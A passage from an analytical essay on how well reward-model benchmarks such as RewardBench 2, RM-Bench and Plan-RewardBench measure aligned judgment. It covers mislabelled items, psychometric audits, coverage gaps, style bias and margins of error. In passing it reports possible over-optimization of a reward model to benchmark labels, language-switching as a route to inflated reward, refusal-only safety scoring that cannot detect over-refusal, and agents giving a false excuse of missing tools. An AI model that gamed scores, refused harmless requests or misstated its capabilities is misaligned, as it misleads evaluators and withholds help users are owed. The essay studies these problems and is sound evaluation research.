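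The correctness half has 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single language model, and automatic checks, such as running code against tests, determine which are right. Frick and colleagues chose this standard because style has no effect on the checks. They treat correctness as a stand-in for human preference by assuming that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That assumption may hold for experts, but the evidence on assertive answers and flattery suggests that it's less reliable for ordinary voters.

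The Skywork model scores 77.3 on the preference half and 83.4 on the correctness half. The lower preference score may not mean worse judgment, because voters disagree with one another and no reward model could match them all.

Among reasonably good reward models, a high RewardBench 2 score appears to be better evidence of agreement with an answer key than of agreement with voters. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 with PPE's preference half and 0.95 with its correctness half. But three of those models were made deliberately bad by training them on reversed preferences, and almost any benchmark would rank them last. Without them, the published scores give correlations of about 0.46 with preference and 0.81 with correctness. These figures are rough, since they come from only 14 models whose preference scores all lie within four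 points of each other.

A benchmark can also state its standard in every item. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces RABench, in which the reward model receives a written principle along with the prompt and ranks the responses by how well they follow it. The correct ranking of the same responses may differ between a customer-service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should be thorough. Yu and colleagues found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles.

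### Whose preferences count

A developer who uses human preference as the standard still has to decide whose preferences to use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 items, each built from one person's question and a list of points that person would want an answer to address. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, was given some of the person's earlier posts and generated both responses, with instructions to cover the listed points in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one. A response therefore counts as preferred because it covers the list, not because the person who asked the question chose it.

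One of them was bored with a PhD and wondered whether to tell the supervisor. The list included communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The chosen and rejected responses both give reasonable advice. The chosen one recommends an open conversation proposing a change of direction, while the rejected one recommends reshaping the research around newer interests.

The table compares accuracy on these items, where random guessing yields 50%, with scores on RewardBench 2.

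| Model | RewardBench 2 | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | Personalized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 56.3 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 65.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 64.3 | 62.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 74.7 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 66.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | – | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, given the list | – | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

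Gemini-3-Flash did best of all the models tested under the ordinary procedure, and its highest score was 75.9%, in lifestyle. Among the four scalar models in the table, a gap of almost 28 points on RewardBench 2 corresponds to a gap of less than three points here. In lifestyle, the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model even scores higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

These low scores may reflect missing information rather than bad judgment, because Ma and colleagues normally gave the reward models neither the list nor the earlier posts. A scalar model received only a question and a response, and nothing about who was asking. Gemini was almost always right when given the list, so the labels are consistent once the judge has the standard. Adding the earlier posts directly to the input made general reward models less accurate, but using a separate model to predict the list from those posts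 recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original result.

Some of the accuracy above 50% also has little to do with personal preference. Human annotators rated the rejected responses 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on five-point scales of factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues describe the two responses as differing only in how well they suit the person. Simple classifiers trained on these items, using only features such as sentence length or how often common function words appear, reached 61% to 65%, only slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

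A reward model that has no information about the user has to apply the same general preferences to everyone, and those preferences may suit some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studied reward models' opinions on controversial subjects and found them poorly aligned with several demographic groups. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective was not enough to fix this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five models, including two that had led the original RewardBench when they were released, and found that better reward models do not necessarily have less social bias.

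### What developers claim

A benchmark paper or model release often makes claims of different strengths. Liu and colleagues list "alignment with human preferences" among the Skywork models' strengths, along with correctness, safety and best-of-N performance. Most of their evidence is accuracy on seven benchmarks, which supports claims about similar items and better responses more than any claim about aligned judgment. They also attribute the models' success at judging instruction-following to "learning a pure representation of preferences", but a high score on those items can't establish how the models produce their judgments. Elsewhere they are more cautious and advise against judging a reward model by a single benchmark.

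Malik and colleagues' abstract describes RewardBench 2 scores as "highly correlated with downstream performance", which could cover both best-of-N selection and RLHF training. In their conclusion, they endorse the score as a strong signal for best-of-N selection, but call high accuracy only a prerequisite for good RLHF training, "not sufficient" by itself.

Ma and colleagues go further and call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The claim covers training as well as selection, and it is based on a comparison of six reward models.

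Frick and colleagues say the "ultimate test" of a reward model is whether RLHF with it produces a good language model. They present PPE as linked to that outcome, so they too are making a claim about training. They measured the trained models' quality by collecting votes on Chatbot Arena. A reward model could pass that test by favouring answers that please voters but contain errors the voters miss, so passing would not show that its judgments match a standard of correctness.

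## Whether the benchmark's labels are right

Kane's scoring inference assumes that the benchmark's labels are right, and almost every claim about the Skywork model depends on that assumption. If a label is wrong, a reward model that ranks the responses correctly loses a point, and one that makes the same mistake as the benchmark gains a point.

### How labels go wrong

Benchmark designers have several ways of deciding which response is best, and each tends to fail differently.

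For RewardBench 2's mathematics items, Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of several language models and took the most common final answer as correct. That answer is wrong when most models make the same mistake. Matching answers is also hard, because two correct answers may differ in rounding or units. A small language model did the matching, and the designers seem to have missed at least one error in their hand check. In that item, the prompt asks for *v* in an equation with two different constants, *c* and *C*. The response labelled best confuses the two constants, while a rejected one distinguishes them and solves the equation.

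For factuality, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the designers threw out the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This only helps if the two models make different mistakes. One prompt is "Describe frozen Venusian planet". The response labelled as best only explains that Venus is hot. A rejected response also mentions the heat but then describes the frozen world the user wanted. A judge that checks only for factual errors has little basis for preferring the rejected response.

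Programs that check exact constraints can miscount, or reward responses that follow only the letter of a request. One RewardBench 2 prompt requires at least ten single-word palindromes of five letters or more. By Land and Bikel's count, the response labelled best has seven valid palindromes and a rejected response has eight, so both fail the constraint and the rejected one comes closer to meeting it.

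Designers can also make the worse response themselves. For RM-Bench's chat items, GPT-4o wrote a good response and then a copy with planted factual errors. Each response came in several styles, and the hard items pair a very short good response with a long, formatted bad one. Sometimes the shortening removes too much. For a question about how to make escargot, the "good" response is a one-sentence summary, while the "bad" one is a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature. RewardBench 2's Focus items use off-topic responses instead of planted errors, and the designers checked the method but not every item. In one item about dyes in brain scans, the on-topic response contains medical errors, while a rejected one is accurate but drifts into liver imaging.

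Human choices, such as the votes in PPE's preference half, go wrong when people miss an error or like being agreed with.

Errors can also pass from one benchmark to another. JudgeBench, which tests judges on pairs of responses to difficult questions, took some of its answer keys from an older test, MMLU-Pro. One question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's key gave 198.7, apparently because of a mistake when its makers turned the problem into multiple choice. JudgeBench then labelled a response giving 198.7 as better than one giving 202.7, though both are wrong.

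### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of answers

Checking 20,000 labels by hand is impractical. Land, who also worked on RewardBench 2, and Bikel looked for suspicious ones with item response theory, a set of statistical models that testing organizations use to estimate test takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Their version has four parameters for each item. The probability that a model of ability *θ* matches the label is

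$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The floor *c* is the probability that a very weak model matches the label, perhaps by guessing. The ceiling *d*, or upper asymptote, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model does. If *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 1, a model of ability −1 matches the label 34% of the time and a model of ability 2 matches it 99% of the time.

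Psychometricians added the ceiling to allow for careless mistakes by able people. Land and Bikel realized that it also reveals bad labels. If a label is wrong, the strongest models' answers should differ from it, so the curve should fall as ability increases.

They first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, which kept most suspect labels from distorting the scale. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling set to 1, so that the curve could only rise or stay flat, and once with it set to 0, so that the curve could only fall or stay flat. For each fit they took the logarithm of the probability the curve gave to each model's actual result and averaged it over models. This average log-likelihood is closer to zero when the fit is better. The mislabel score is the average with a ceiling of 0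 minus the average with a ceiling of 1.

Suppose ten models answer an item. Four of the five weaker ones (ability −1) match the label, but only one of the five stronger ones (ability 1) does.

- With the ceiling at 1, the best available curve is flat at the overall rate of 50%. The average log-likelihood is ln 0.5 = −0.693.
- With the ceiling at 0, the curve can pass through 80% for the weaker models and 20% for the stronger ones. The average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500.

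The mislabel score is −0.500 − (−0.693) = 0.193. Because the score is positive, the method flags the item as possibly mislabeled. If the stronger models had matched the label instead, the score would have been −0.193. A hard item with a correct label also gets a negative score if the few models that solve it are strong, so the method doesn't flag items just for being hard.

Estimating the ceiling freely is less reliable because the fitting procedure can settle on a poor solution. For one mislabelled RewardBench 2 item, the free estimate was an unremarkable 0.73, but comparing the two forced fits revealed the problem.

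### What the audit found

Land and Bikel ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) test judges, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. After they removed ties and items on which all the generative models agreed, 19,164 items remained.

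GPT-5.4 checked the suspect items by reading other models' arguments for and against each label, then classified each item as correct, mislabelled or subjective. Excluding subjective items, it judged 95% of the 200 most suspect items to be mislabelled. Simply counting how often the ten strongest models rejected the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

In all, 874 items had a positive score, about 5% of those fitted. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the 874 as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But that 3% is about 550 items, so the method probably misses many doubtful labels.

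Using one strong model to decide whether other strong models were right is somewhat circular. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias that strong models share. Land and Bikel reviewed every item scoring above 0.05 by hand, except those from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test whose questions experts had already validated. The method flagged six of GPQA Diamond's 165 questions. On these, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong answer. A bad label would produce the same pattern, so a positive score is a reason to check an item but doesn't prove an error.

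The share of flagged items varies widely between benchmarks and even within them.

| Items | Where the labels come from | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | Constraint-checking programs | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two agreeing model judges | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | Responses made off-topic on purpose | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, math | Majority vote and hand check | 9% |
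| RewardBench 2, safety | Model judge with written rules, plus hand checks | 7% |
| RM-Bench, hard chat | Planted errors, with length and style varied | 32% |
| RM-Bench, hard math | Match with a known answer | 3% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Answer key from MMLU-Pro | 14% |
| RewardBench, chat | Responses from a high-rated and a low-rated model | 13% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | Program tests and existing math labels | under 1% |

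Labels that depend on a known answer or a working program are the most accurate overall, though JudgeBench's knowledge items show that a known answer can be wrong. RewardBench 2's math items suggest that hand checking doesn't guarantee correct labels either. It is also unclear how much hand checking took place, since Malik and colleagues report verifying every safety item, while Land and Bikel put the share at roughly half.

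Land and Bikel traced the errors to three sources. The most common was a construction rule used as a proxy for quality, as in the escargot item. The other two were errors copied from older datasets, like the hawk's prey, and items with no single best answer, such as a choice between two decent slogans for an environmental group.

The method flagged 139 of 1,373 items, or 10%, across the five audited RewardBench 2 domains, which exclude Ties. Only 63 of these scored above 0.05, and some of the 63 were false alarms or matters of taste. Errors on this scale could hardly make a bad reward model look good, but they matter when comparing models a point or two apart. If all the flagged labels in the precise instruction following domain were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 79% there.

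### The Skywork model's agreement with wrong labels

An accurate reward model should disagree with most wrong labels. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched the labels that the audit identified as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models, and far more often than any other group of models in the audit. There was no similar gap on the multiple-choice tests.

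Contamination is one of two explanations that Land and Bikel leave open. It means that benchmark items or close relatives of them were in the training data. Liu and colleagues drew their preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, some of which may overlap with the material that benchmark designers use. A model trained on an item with its wrong label could have learned that label. Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models, so outsiders can't check for contamination.

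The other explanation is over-optimization to the benchmarks. Developers who can see benchmark scores may keep the data and training choices that raise them, and some of those choices will raise scores only because they lead the model to reproduce labelling mistakes. This can happen even if no benchmark items are in the training data. Liu and colleagues tracked an early version of this 8-billion-parameter model on six public benchmarks during training. However, they say they chose between versions of their reward model by accuracy on their own human-checked data, so the tracking shows only that over-optimization was possible.

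Another Skywork model slightly weakens the case for simple contamination. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model of about the same size on the same 26 million pairs, but based it on Qwen3 instead of Llama. The Qwen3 version scored 70.1 on RM-Bench's hard items, compared with 86.5 for the Llama version. Both models would have had access to any leaked items, so leakage explains the gap only if the Llama version memorized much more.

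Land and Bikel also acknowledge that a model's choices may match a benchmark's labelling patterns for other reasons. For example, if the Skywork model had learned in training to discount length and formatting heavily, it might choose the one-sentence escargot answer without having seen RM-Bench.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the 84.1 on RewardBench 2. More than two thirds of the flagged preference items come from RM-Bench, so the 78% mostly reflects behaviour on that benchmark. RewardBench 2 had not come out when Liu and colleagues tracked their early version. Still, if the 40-point gap also held on the 63 RewardBench 2 items that scored above 0.05, it would account for a little under two points of accuracy. The Skywork model leads the next model in Malik and colleagues' table by two points.

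### A check that found almost no errors

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result for the original RewardBench. The team took 50 of the items that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, where one would expect bad labels to be concentrated. Three senior PhD students in language technology judged each item, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50 (98%).

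The two results conflict less than they seem to. The audit flagged only about 4% of the items in the original RewardBench, a much lower rate than for RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench's hard chat. And finding one error in 50 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11% among items of this kind.

The choice of items probably matters too. Ahrabian and colleagues built their reward models from language models with at most about 10 billion parameters and trained them on a fairly small dataset. Such models get many items wrong because the items are hard. The audit instead looked for labels that models reject more often as they get stronger, which required much stronger models.

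The annotators also had a different task from GPT-5.4. Three annotators choosing between two responses always produce a majority, even when neither response is clearly better, whereas GPT-5.4 could call an item subjective. A pair of equally good slogans could therefore count as a confirmed label in one study and a doubtful one in the other.

### Whether people's choices record stable preferences

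When a label comes from a person's choice rather than an answer key, there may be no correct answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who rate AI responses often have no settled preference to report. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that the wording of a question can produce the opinion it seems to measure.

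PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses from 0 to 100, contains some accidental repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then narrowed these to 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and sorted them by likely cause:

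- In 25 cases they saw no plausible basis for a preference at all. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases the person seemed to have built a judgment on the spot. A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt.
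- One seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

These figures cover only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The sorting also relied on the researchers' view of what someone could reasonably care about. Scoring a single response from 0 to 100 is also harder than choosing the better of two. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

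Inconsistency would matter less if it averaged out, but it may not. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, again from 0 to 100. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of the same request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who marks everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Some of the difference may come from people who stay at the top of the scale.

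Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the process of collecting preferences. Researchers can show some items twice, reword others without changing their meaning, and swap the order of the two responses. They can then exclude or give less weight to ratings that don't reflect a stable preference, and redesign tasks that people misunderstand. No one has yet tested whether any of this produces better reward models. These checks would also miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the researchers meant "informative". Finding that kind of misunderstanding requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters.

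Having people vote twice on the same pair would help estimate the highest score a reward model could reach on a benchmark. Suppose each vote matches the voter's settled preference 90% of the time, with slips occurring at random. Two votes by the same person on the same pair would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and a reward model that always predicted the voter's settled preference would still score only 90%. The Skywork model's 77.3 on PPE's preference half would be much more impressive if the highest possible score were 80 than if it were 95.

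## Which judgments the benchmark's items cover

A benchmark can have perfect labels and still test the wrong judgments. If every RewardBench 2 item were a geometry problem, a high score would be good evidence that a reward model can judge geometry answers, but almost no evidence of how well it judges responses to dangerous requests. Evidence about a test's content bears mainly on Kane's generalization and extrapolation inferences.

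### How test makers plan a test's content

Testing organizations usually start by defining the domain, the knowledge and skills that a test covers. For the 40-question algebra placement test, the definition might include equations, functions and word problems but exclude geometry. The test makers then write a blueprint, a table that sets how many questions each part of the domain gets. If calculus relies heavily on functions, they might assign 12 of the 40 questions to functions.

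Experts who didn't write the questions then check them against the blueprint. In 1975, the industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarize their opinions. Each expert says whether an item is essential, and the content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where *N* is the number of experts and *n*ₑ is the number who call the item essential. If 9 out of 10 do, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. If only 5 do, it is 0. The ratio applies only to items that exist, so experts also have to look for gaps. A test with 40 excellent questions about equations could get a high ratio on every item and still leave out functions.

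### A blueprint for aligned judgment

Aligned judgment is a much wider domain than algebra. The table compares one possible blueprint for judging a general-purpose assistant with RewardBench 2.

| Part of the domain | Coverage in RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Rejecting false statements | 475 Factuality items |
| Recognizing correct reasoning | 183 Math items, including some physics and chemistry; no programming domain |
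| Checking instructions | 160 items, each with a constraint that a program can check |
| Preferring refusals of harmful requests | 450 Safety items |
| Preferring help with harmless requests that sound harmful | None in the Safety domain |
| Preferring answers to the question asked | 495 Focus items |
| Treating equally correct answers alike | 102 Ties items |
| Weighing one merit against another | Avoided on purpose |
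| Choosing where values conflict | Debated safety categories left out on purpose |
| Judging in other languages | No domain |
| Judging long research reports | No domain |
| Judging an agent's sequence of actions | No domain |

The Safety domain tests only whether a reward model prefers refusing to complying. Malik and colleagues built each item from one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. By contrast, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes 157 harmless prompts, such as one about killing an enemy in a video game, for which refusing is the wrong answer. The Skywork model's 96.7 on Safety is evidence that it prefers refusals when a request is harmful, but not that it can tell when a refusal is needed.

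Messick called gaps like this one construct underrepresentation. Some omissions in the table are sensible, since designers can't write a single answer key for questions on which people reasonably disagree. But even these omissions limit the conclusions that the score can support.

### Other languages

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) translates most of the original RewardBench from English into 23 other languages. Generative reward models did about 3% worse on average than in English, while scalar models did more than 8% worse. One scalar model scored 79.8 in Spanish and 64.0 in Hebrew. The ranking of models changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between English and multilingual scores.

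Those models date from 2024, and newer ones do better. *CroCo* (2026) reports that the Qwen3-based 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-V2 family outperforms the original baselines. But English scores can still mislead someone choosing among the top models. In *mR3* (2025), reward models trained only on English data had the best results on RewardBench but fell behind on three multilingual benchmarks. The languages in M-RewardBench may also be the easier ones. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that none of them is low-resource, meaning short of training text, and adds Kazakh to its own benchmark for that reason.

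Translating the items covers only some of the missing judgments, because each item still compares two responses in the same language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored the same translated material and found that reward models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web. They then set one cutoff for all languages, at the median score, and counted the responses above it. An earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had 93% pairwise accuracy in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it scored 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones above the cutoff.

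One prompt in that study asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse response, which accepts the premise, scored −4.51 in English and failed the cutoff. Its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed, even though the model ranked the two responses correctly in both languages. This kind of error affects safety filters and could reward a policy for switching languages in RLHF, but it doesn't affect best-of-N selection if all the candidates are in one language. A benchmark could detect it by comparing responses across languages.

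### Long reports and agents' actions

Some AI systems search the web and write research reports, often several thousand words long. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected such reports and grouped those on the same question into pairs, triplets and sets of four, with similar lengths within each group. The sets of four have the same format as an ordinary RewardBench 2 item. The Skywork model picked the best report in 22 of the 33 sets (66.7%), compared with an average of 84.7% across the five RewardBench 2 domains that use this format.

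The order of the models changes too. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores below the Skywork model on RewardBench 2 (77.7 to 84.1) but above it on the 160 pairs of reports (81.9% to 68.1%). The labels may slightly favor Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the reports from one of the two source datasets. However, GPT-4.1 and models from Qwen and Kimi also beat the Skywork model on these pairs by at least 12 points.

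Liu, Zhong and colleagues nevertheless found a strong correlation with RewardBench 2 and concluded that conventional benchmarks are an effective proxy for judging reports. That may be true across models ranging from very weak to strong, but the proxy is a poor basis for choosing between two good models, as the comparison with Gemini shows.

Many of the generative judges' errors came from applying the wrong standard. The judges had not seen the detailed scoring guides behind the labels, and in 63.5% of the 52 failures the team examined, the judge had used criteria unrelated to the guide. In one case, the guide gave the most weight to explaining why small models learn better from a larger model's outputs than from reinforcement learning. The report that explained this scored 0.556 and the other scored 0.333, but all three judges preferred the lower-scoring report.

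Agents pose a different problem, because a reward model has to judge a whole record of messages, tool calls and results. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of such records. The Skywork model scored 65.9%, and no model tested exceeded 70%. Guessing yields 50% here, so a judge that reliably answered 32% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would match the Skywork model. On the five RewardBench 2 domains with four options, the same calculation puts the share answered reliably at about 80%. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores almost eight points below the Skywork model on RewardBench 2 but three points above it on Plan-RewardBench.

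The largest drop is in safety. The Skywork model scored 53.9% on the pairs that test refusals, compared with 96.7% in RewardBench 2's Safety domain. With only 51 refusal pairs, the standard error is about seven points, so the score is indistinguishable from guessing, but it is far below GPT-5's 84.8%.

The two benchmarks use the same name for different judgments. In RewardBench 2, the reward model only has to prefer a refusal to compliance. In Plan-RewardBench, the worse agent may refuse too, but only after taking some harmful steps. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that judges tended to favor an agent that said it lacked the tools for a harmful task over one that refused on principle, although the first agent's reason would no longer apply if it were given the tools.

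### Conflicts with no agreed answer

*Diverging Preferences* reports that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets, mostly because their tastes differed rather than because they made mistakes. A benchmark can cover such cases by stating whose preferences count. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs responses that express opposing values, for example on religion or immigration, and gives the reward model a profile of the user. The correct response is the one that fits the profile.

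With a full profile of around 200 statements about values and four about style, even the best models were right less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, they exceeded 99%. The second figure is high partly because the team kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was always right under this condition. The difference still suggests that the models struggled to find the relevant facts in a long profile. When the user's values favoured one response and their preferred style the other, and the models weren't told which mattered more, all six tended to follow style. The gap averaged 33 percentage points and was 47 for a Skywork model built on Qwen3.

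A general benchmark score can be good evidence about some judgments the benchmark's items don't cover and useless for others. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared 24 models' scores on the original RewardBench with their results on social and moral judgments. RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions that have an answer key, 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes, and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes.

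Adding new domains to a benchmark can also introduce new faults. In the same study, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B chose the morally acceptable action in only 39.4% of one group of pairs, but in 99.6% of them when the prompt had clearer instructions. The low score reflected how the researchers posed the question more than the model's moral judgment.

### Separating style from substance

That is an example of Messick's other threat, construct-irrelevant variance. RM-Bench tests for a common source, a preference for long or neatly formatted answers. For each of its 1,327 prompts, Liu, Yao and colleagues prepared a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine results per prompt.

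| Correct response | Against concise wrong response | Against detailed wrong response | Against formatted wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons and the plainer style in hard ones. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones. If it guessed on the normal ones, it would average 50%, the same as a model that guessed on every comparison. The gap between easy and hard accuracy can therefore reveal a style bias that the average does not show.

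In one example, a correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a 2024 reward model scored it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the statement wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, so the model barely passed the normal comparison. It failed the hard comparison because it scored a longer version of the wrong statement 4.66.

In 2024, the best average among the nearly 40 models tested was about 70%, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, worse than guessing. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 86.5% on the same comparisons. Some of this gain may come from learning to prefer short answers even when they leave out too much, since Land and Bikel's audit flagged 32% of the hard chat items as possibly mislabelled. But chat is one of four equally weighted domains, so those items could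 account for at most about eight points of the 40-point rise.

A reward model can score low on hard comparisons even if it can recognize errors. Yu and colleagues tested their reward model on RM-Bench with different written principles. It did much better on hard comparisons when the principle put accuracy ahead of length than when the principle treated them as equally important. Benchmark designers therefore need to state their standard before they count a preference for detail as a fault.

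### How the weights change the winner

A blueprint sets how much each part of the domain counts, and those weights can determine which model ranks highest. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, but users may have good reasons to weight them differently. *Beyond Rubrics*, for example, drops the Ties domain because it does not suit the paper's setup.

Suppose a company is building a mathematics tutor. It drops Focus because its language model rarely strays from the question, drops Ties because most of its exercises have one correct answer, and counts Math twice. The Skywork model's score is then (84.6 + 66.3 + 2 × 77.6 + 96.7)/5, or about 80.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro's is (75.5 + 61.9 + 2 × 89.8 + 88.1)/5, or about 81.0.

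| Weights | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Six domains by number of items | 88.7 | 80.4 |
| Six domains equally | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Without Focus and Ties, the rest equally | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| Without Focus and Ties, Math twice | 80.6 | 81.0 |

Gemini's lead of 0.4 points is too small to matter, but the Skywork model's original 4.6-point lead has disappeared. With all six domains included, the two models tie when Math counts about 3.3 times as much as each of the others. Without Focus and Ties, they tie when Math counts 1.8 times as much. Anyone who calls the Skywork model the better judge is therefore also making a claim about which judgments matter and how much.

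### Finding and reporting gaps

Reading thousands of items to look for gaps is slow. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 language model benchmarks. A user describes what they want to test, such as "writing programs in Go". A language model writes three sample test questions, the tool retrieves the existing items closest to them in meaning, and another model removes those clearly off topic.

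The tool exposes gaps when the user changes one facet of a skill and keeps the rest fixed. For writing a function, a model judged 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant when the language was Python, 28.6% when it was Java, and 10.0% when it was Go. A high "programming" score from these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of performance on Go. These percentages are only a rough guide to coverage, because they don't show how many suitable items exist and the model was sometimes more generous than people. For one set of broad skills, it gave retrieved items an average relevance of 0.91, compared with 0.80 from human practitioners.

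Searching a reward model benchmark this way would require comparing responses as well as prompts. A search for prompts about weapons could find hundreds of safety items without showing that the best response to every one is a refusal.

Designers could make such gaps visible by publishing a coverage statement with:

- the intended domain and standard, including what they left out and why;
- the number of items in each part and its share of the final score;
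- what makes the best response better in each part, and whether the answer always goes the same way, as it does in Safety;
- the languages, response lengths and kinds of interaction covered;
- who checked the items against the blueprint, and how often they agreed;
- how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

With a statement of which judgments RewardBench 2's items cover, a developer of a multilingual research agent could see that the Skywork model's score of 84.1 covers little of the agent's work. The developer would then need results from benchmarks such as M-RewardBench, DeepResearch RewardBench and Plan-RewardBench before choosing the model.

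## Whether a score holds on new items and new wording

The Skywork model scored 84.1 on the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, each in a single wording. A developer will use the model on other prompts and with other wording. Expecting a similar score under those conditions is Kane's generalization inference, and almost every other conclusion from a test score depends on it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the inference from a benchmark score to new items. One is that the items must be independent of the model. The Skywork model's unusual agreement with wrong labels casts doubt on this independence. Some dependence, such as that created by choosing between model versions by their benchmark scores, doesn't always invalidate the inference, but it can make the margin of error much wider.

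The items must also be independent draws from one population. RewardBench 2 meets this condition only roughly, because Malik and colleagues cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865 through manual checks and filtering. At best, the score generalizes to prompts that would pass the same filters, with responses from similar language models. Finally, there must be enough items, and a formula can show how many.

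### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For precise instruction following, the standard error is √(0.663 × 0.337 / 160), or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 7 points either way, so the model's accuracy on all such items could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 74%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,150 items.

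The table applies the formula to every domain. It treats the Ties score as simple accuracy, which is only an approximation.

| Domain | Items | Skywork 8B | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | ±3.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | ±7.3 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | ±6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | ±1.7 |
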